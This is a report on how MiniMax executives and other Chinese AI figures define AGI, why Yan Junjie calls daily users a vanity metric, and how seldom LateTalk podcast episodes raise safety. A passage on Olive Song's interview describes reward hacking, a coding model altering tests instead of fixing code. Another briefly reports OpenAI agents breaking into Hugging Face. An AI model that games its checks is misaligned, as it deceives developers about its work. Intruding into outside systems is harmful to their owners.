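Yan Junjie (闫俊杰), founder and chief executive of the Shanghai model company MiniMax, told LatePost that daily active users were a "vanity metric" for an AI company. The interview probably dates from January 2025, and it is unclear whether LateTalk released it as an episode or LatePost only printed it. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), translated from 36Kr, quotes a similar argument he had recently made to an unnamed interviewer. Later speeches by Yan and a colleague explain the reasoning more fully, but they are not evidence of what he said to LatePost.

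### MiniMax's definition of AGI

MiniMax defines AGI as an agent that can pass a generalised Turing test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original 1950 test if a person exchanging written messages with it can't reliably tell it from a human. MiniMax extends the test to images, video and sound. In *SHF2026|Mars Xue*, a speech at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum, Xue (2026) said the company had used this definition since its founding and had therefore built language, video and audio models from the start.

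The definition is about how a system appears to the people dealing with it, not how much work it can do. A system might hold a convincing video call and still be unable to run an accounts department. Xue, a vice-president of MiniMax, used a separate five-level scale for work, which closely resembles one OpenAI introduced in 2024. A level-one model chats and answers simple questions, and a level-two model reasons before answering. A level-three model is an agent that plans a task and delivers the result. A level-four model can innovate, and a level-five model can run a complex organisation, like the chief executive of a large group.

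Xue thought models were close to the third level in coding and would follow the same curve in other knowledge work. He expected them to reach top professional standards in office tasks, such as making presentations, within one or two years. He gave no date for the fourth or fifth level.

Yan is certain that AGI will come but vague about when. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that it "will definitely be realized" and would serve the broader public, according to TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). His only numerical forecast was that running the best models could become ten times cheaper in a year or two. A heading in his early 2026 interview with 环球时报 (Global Times), a state-run newspaper, contains a forecast of disruptive development in 2027, which could mean something well short of AGI.

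### Why the model comes before the users

Consumer internet companies grow through a loop in which more users produce more data, the data improves the recommendations, and better recommendations keep users on the service. Yan thinks Chinese AI companies were wrong to assume that large models work the same way. According to KrASIA, the ten leading Chinese chatbot apps had run more than 6.25 million advertisements, at a cost of about 1.5 billion yuan, after Moonshot began advertising heavily. That spending could buy daily users without improving any of the models, which is a good reason to call the number of daily users a vanity metric.

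Xue argued that models improve in jumps, every three to six months, and that each jump creates a new market. He gave coding as an example. A year earlier, people had estimated its market by multiplying the salaries of the world's 30 million programmers by the share they guessed a model would replace. Then models became good enough that people who had never learned to program could use them, and the estimate no longer made sense. A company that had spent the year on advertising would have gained users for a product about to become obsolete.

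The expected fall in error rates supports the same conclusion, because advertising can't make a model complete more tasks. A profile of the company by Turing Post, an AI newsletter, says Yan expects models to go from failing 20 to 30% of the time to failing about 3%. If a task has ten steps and the errors are independent, a model that fails on 25% of the steps completes about 6% of such tasks, while one that fails on 3% completes about 74%.

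MiniMax's character-chat app, Talkie, reportedly had 29.77 million monthly users in December 2024, so Yan was not making excuses for an unpopular product. But he had an interest in the argument, because a start-up can't outspend ByteDance or Tencent on advertising and benefits if investors judge it on its models instead.

Turing Post quotes Yan as saying that consumer apps produce the "diverse, messy, creative data" that general intelligence needs. This also weakens the argument, because it implies that users do improve the model. The two claims could both be true if the variety of data matters more than the number of users, since the ten-millionth user adds little that the first million did not. But most of the quotations in the profile have no stated source, so we can't be sure that Yan put it this way.

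MiniMax's actions largely fit his view. In January 2025 it published the weights of its main models for the first time, and Yan said that if he could start again he would do so from day one. Open release brings criticism and improvements from outside researchers, and a company focused on models needs them more than it needs casual users. When MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a year later, it earmarked 70% of the proceeds for research on large models. Xue still boasted that use of the models had grown sixfold in two months. Model use is a better measure than daily users if customers are paying for it, but he didn't say how much was paid.

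### Other views of AGI

The public titles and notes of LateTalk's other episodes don't explain what guests meant by AGI, so the available comparisons come from other shows. 李's Fudan study includes a review of 31 Chinese podcast episodes from 2024 and early 2025 about Sora, OpenAI's video generator. One of their main debates was whether video leads to AGI.

Bao Fan (鲍凡), chief technology officer of the video-model company Shengshu (生数科技), thought video models lead toward AGI. He said AGI must work across many media, and that video comes closer to human cognition because it combines text, sound and three-dimensional information. Wang Xiaochuan (王小川), founder of the language-model company Baichuan, called Sora a product of one stage of development and not the path to AGI. Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), founder of Moonshot, thought generating video and simulating the physical world were essentially the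 same problem, since a model gets better at both by compressing what it has seen. A model that has learned how objects fall, for example, needs less information to predict the next frame.

Bao and Wang each favoured the route their own company had taken. Founders often choose their companies' direction because of such beliefs and then have good reason to keep defending them, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. The study gives no timeline for any of the three.

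Researchers seem less attached to definitions. Olive Song, a senior researcher at MiniMax, said "We can only know the definition of AGI when we achieve it", according to StationLM's automatic summary, *The Cognitive Revolution*. Her company has had a definition since it was founded. A fixed definition helps a vice-president present a strategy, but a researcher who has watched models pass one test after another may expect the next test to disappoint too.

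Another automatic summary, StationLM's *十字路口Crossing* (2026), covers a Chinese podcast interview with an 18-year-old researcher who was interning at DeepSeek when it released R1. He considered continuous learning essential for AGI, because the weights of current models stay fixed after training. On that view, a model could reach Xue's third level and still lack an ability that AGI requires.

### Counting safety topics

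This section covers the seven LateTalk episodes whose main subjects are clear from public titles, notes or summaries. They date from 17 September 2025 to mid-June 2026 and make up about a fifth of the episodes from that period, which are numbered 133 to 167. Two others, both with the roboticist Gao Yang, are left out because only the guest and episode number are known. An episode counts as raising safety if its title or described topics include loss of control, alignment, misuse of AI or job losses caused by AI.

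| Episode | Date | Main subject | Safety topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Fan, Maimai | 17 September 2025 | Demand for AI staff and their pay | None |
| Review of 2025 | February 2026 | Models, companies, robots, hardware, people | None |
| Chen Yusen, MuleRun | February or early March 2026 | A marketplace for agents | None |
| Han Fengtao, Spirit AI | February or early March 2026 | Robotics and investment | None |
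| Departures from Qwen | March 2026 | Reorganisation at Alibaba | None |
| DeepSeek V4 | 30 April 2026 | How the model works | None |
| Yang Linfeng, Onion Academy | By mid-June 2026 | AI and learning | Misuse, in a broad sense |

The count is one out of seven episodes if misuse includes pupils who let a chatbot do their homework. It is zero if misuse means more serious harm, such as cyberattacks, as it usually does in AI safety. The Maimai episode was about work, but its known topics concern companies competing for staff, not AI replacing them. None of the seven episodes is known to discuss safety at length.

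Seven episodes are too few to show that LateTalk neglects safety. If one episode in ten listed a safety topic, a random seven would include none almost half the time. Even if a third of episodes did, that would happen about 6% of the time. These seven were also included because they have some public record, so they are not a random sample.

Guests can also discuss safety in an episode whose title doesn't mention it. Song's interview shows how this could happen. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well, including tricks. A coding model might earn a high score by changing the test instead of fixing the program. Song said that during this training "the model tries its best to hack a lot of things". This is an alignment problem, because the model learns to raise its score instead of doing what its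 developers wanted, but an engineer may describe it simply as a training problem.

Two events that would have been a good test of the show's interest also fall outside the dates of the seven sampled episodes, so it is unknown whether LateTalk covered either. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, and OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Altman's dismissal could easily have become an episode about corporate power, like the one on Qwen, but the break-in would have been harder to discuss without getting to loss of control.

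The Fudan study does not fill the gap. It found 1,625 AI episodes on Xiaoyuzhou by searching for 16 terms, including GPT, AGI and the names of well-known products, but none of the terms was about safety or alignment. The number of episodes jumped around major releases such as ChatGPT and Sora. The two debates the study singled out from the Sora episodes were both about what the technology could do.

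### What people say elsewhere

Safety does come up when somebody asks about it. In February 2026 the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast Song's interview with Turing Post as *Intelligence with Everyone*. Its chapter list includes "Alignment, safety and feedback", which lasts about five and a half minutes, or a tenth of the episode. The former DeepSeek intern discussed safety and alignment on a Chinese show the same month. Yan reportedly admitted to some fear of AI in an interview with Luo Yonghao (罗永浩), an entrepreneur and talk-show host, but the remark is too general to show whether he worries about loss of control, jobs or something else.

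Xue, speaking without an interviewer, said that MiniMax and other leading laboratories already relied heavily on models to develop the next generation of models, and that coding had passed a "self-recursive threshold" at the end of 2025. He called this loop "very exciting" and did not mention risk, although many safety researchers worry that it could improve models faster than people can check them.

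Yan described the effect on jobs just as cheerfully. He told 环球时报 that "agent interns" wrote code and screened job applications at MiniMax, and that its nearly 400 people could do the work of a thousand. He presented this as a strength, but by his figures it also means about 600 fewer jobs.

Chinese officials discuss AI safety quite openly. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2024 that concern about it was growing quickly among China's leading scientists and policymakers. That July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so officials who use it can also mean data protection or political control.

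### Why safety might be missing

Guests most likely say little about safety because LateTalk is a business programme whose hosts ask about strategy, money and people. The MiniMax examples offer some support for this, since Song discussed alignment when an interviewer raised it and Xue, who chose his own topics, left it out. But she is a researcher and he is an executive, so their jobs may explain the difference just as well. Transcripts would be the most useful evidence. If they show that the hosts rarely ask about safety and that guests answer readily when asked, the questions are the cause.

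Listeners' preferences may matter less than the hosts assume. People who come for company news may skip an hour on alignment, but a Chinese podcast did publish the interview with the DeepSeek intern. LatePost could test this by comparing completion rates for episodes with and without a long discussion of safety.

Commercial interests explain guests' silence about some risks better than others. American laboratories have raised enormous sums while warning about their own technology, so talk of dangerous AGI does not necessarily frighten investors. Present-day harm is more awkward for companies to discuss. Talkie temporarily disappeared from the American App Store in late 2024, and a year later Chinese regulators announced stricter oversight of chatbots, including content about suicide, according to Turing Post. A founder about to list his company would have little reason to mention such problems.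 If commercial caution is the cause, guests would probably avoid these questions even when the hosts ask them directly, and speak more freely after leaving their companies.

Limits on public speech are real but explain less. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, spent part of an episode on censors' efforts to control podcasting in China. The Fudan study also found that Xiaoyuzhou's editors tended to avoid or set aside disputed subjects, or to balance them by selecting comments. The government itself promotes AI safety, so the general subject can't be forbidden. Criticising a regulator or a favoured company is riskier, and a host might avoid an episode that could lead to such criticism. Comparing the original recordings with the published versions would show what the producers removed, but not what speakers had already decided not to say.

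Some guests may not be worried. Yan's public confidence that AGI will serve ordinary people fits that explanation, but his reported fear counts against it. An anonymous survey of people who work at Chinese laboratories would be better evidence than any interview, especially if it asked how much computing power and staff time their employers devote to safety. A company that devotes a lot to safety but rarely mentions it in public has a reason for keeping quiet other than a lack of worry.
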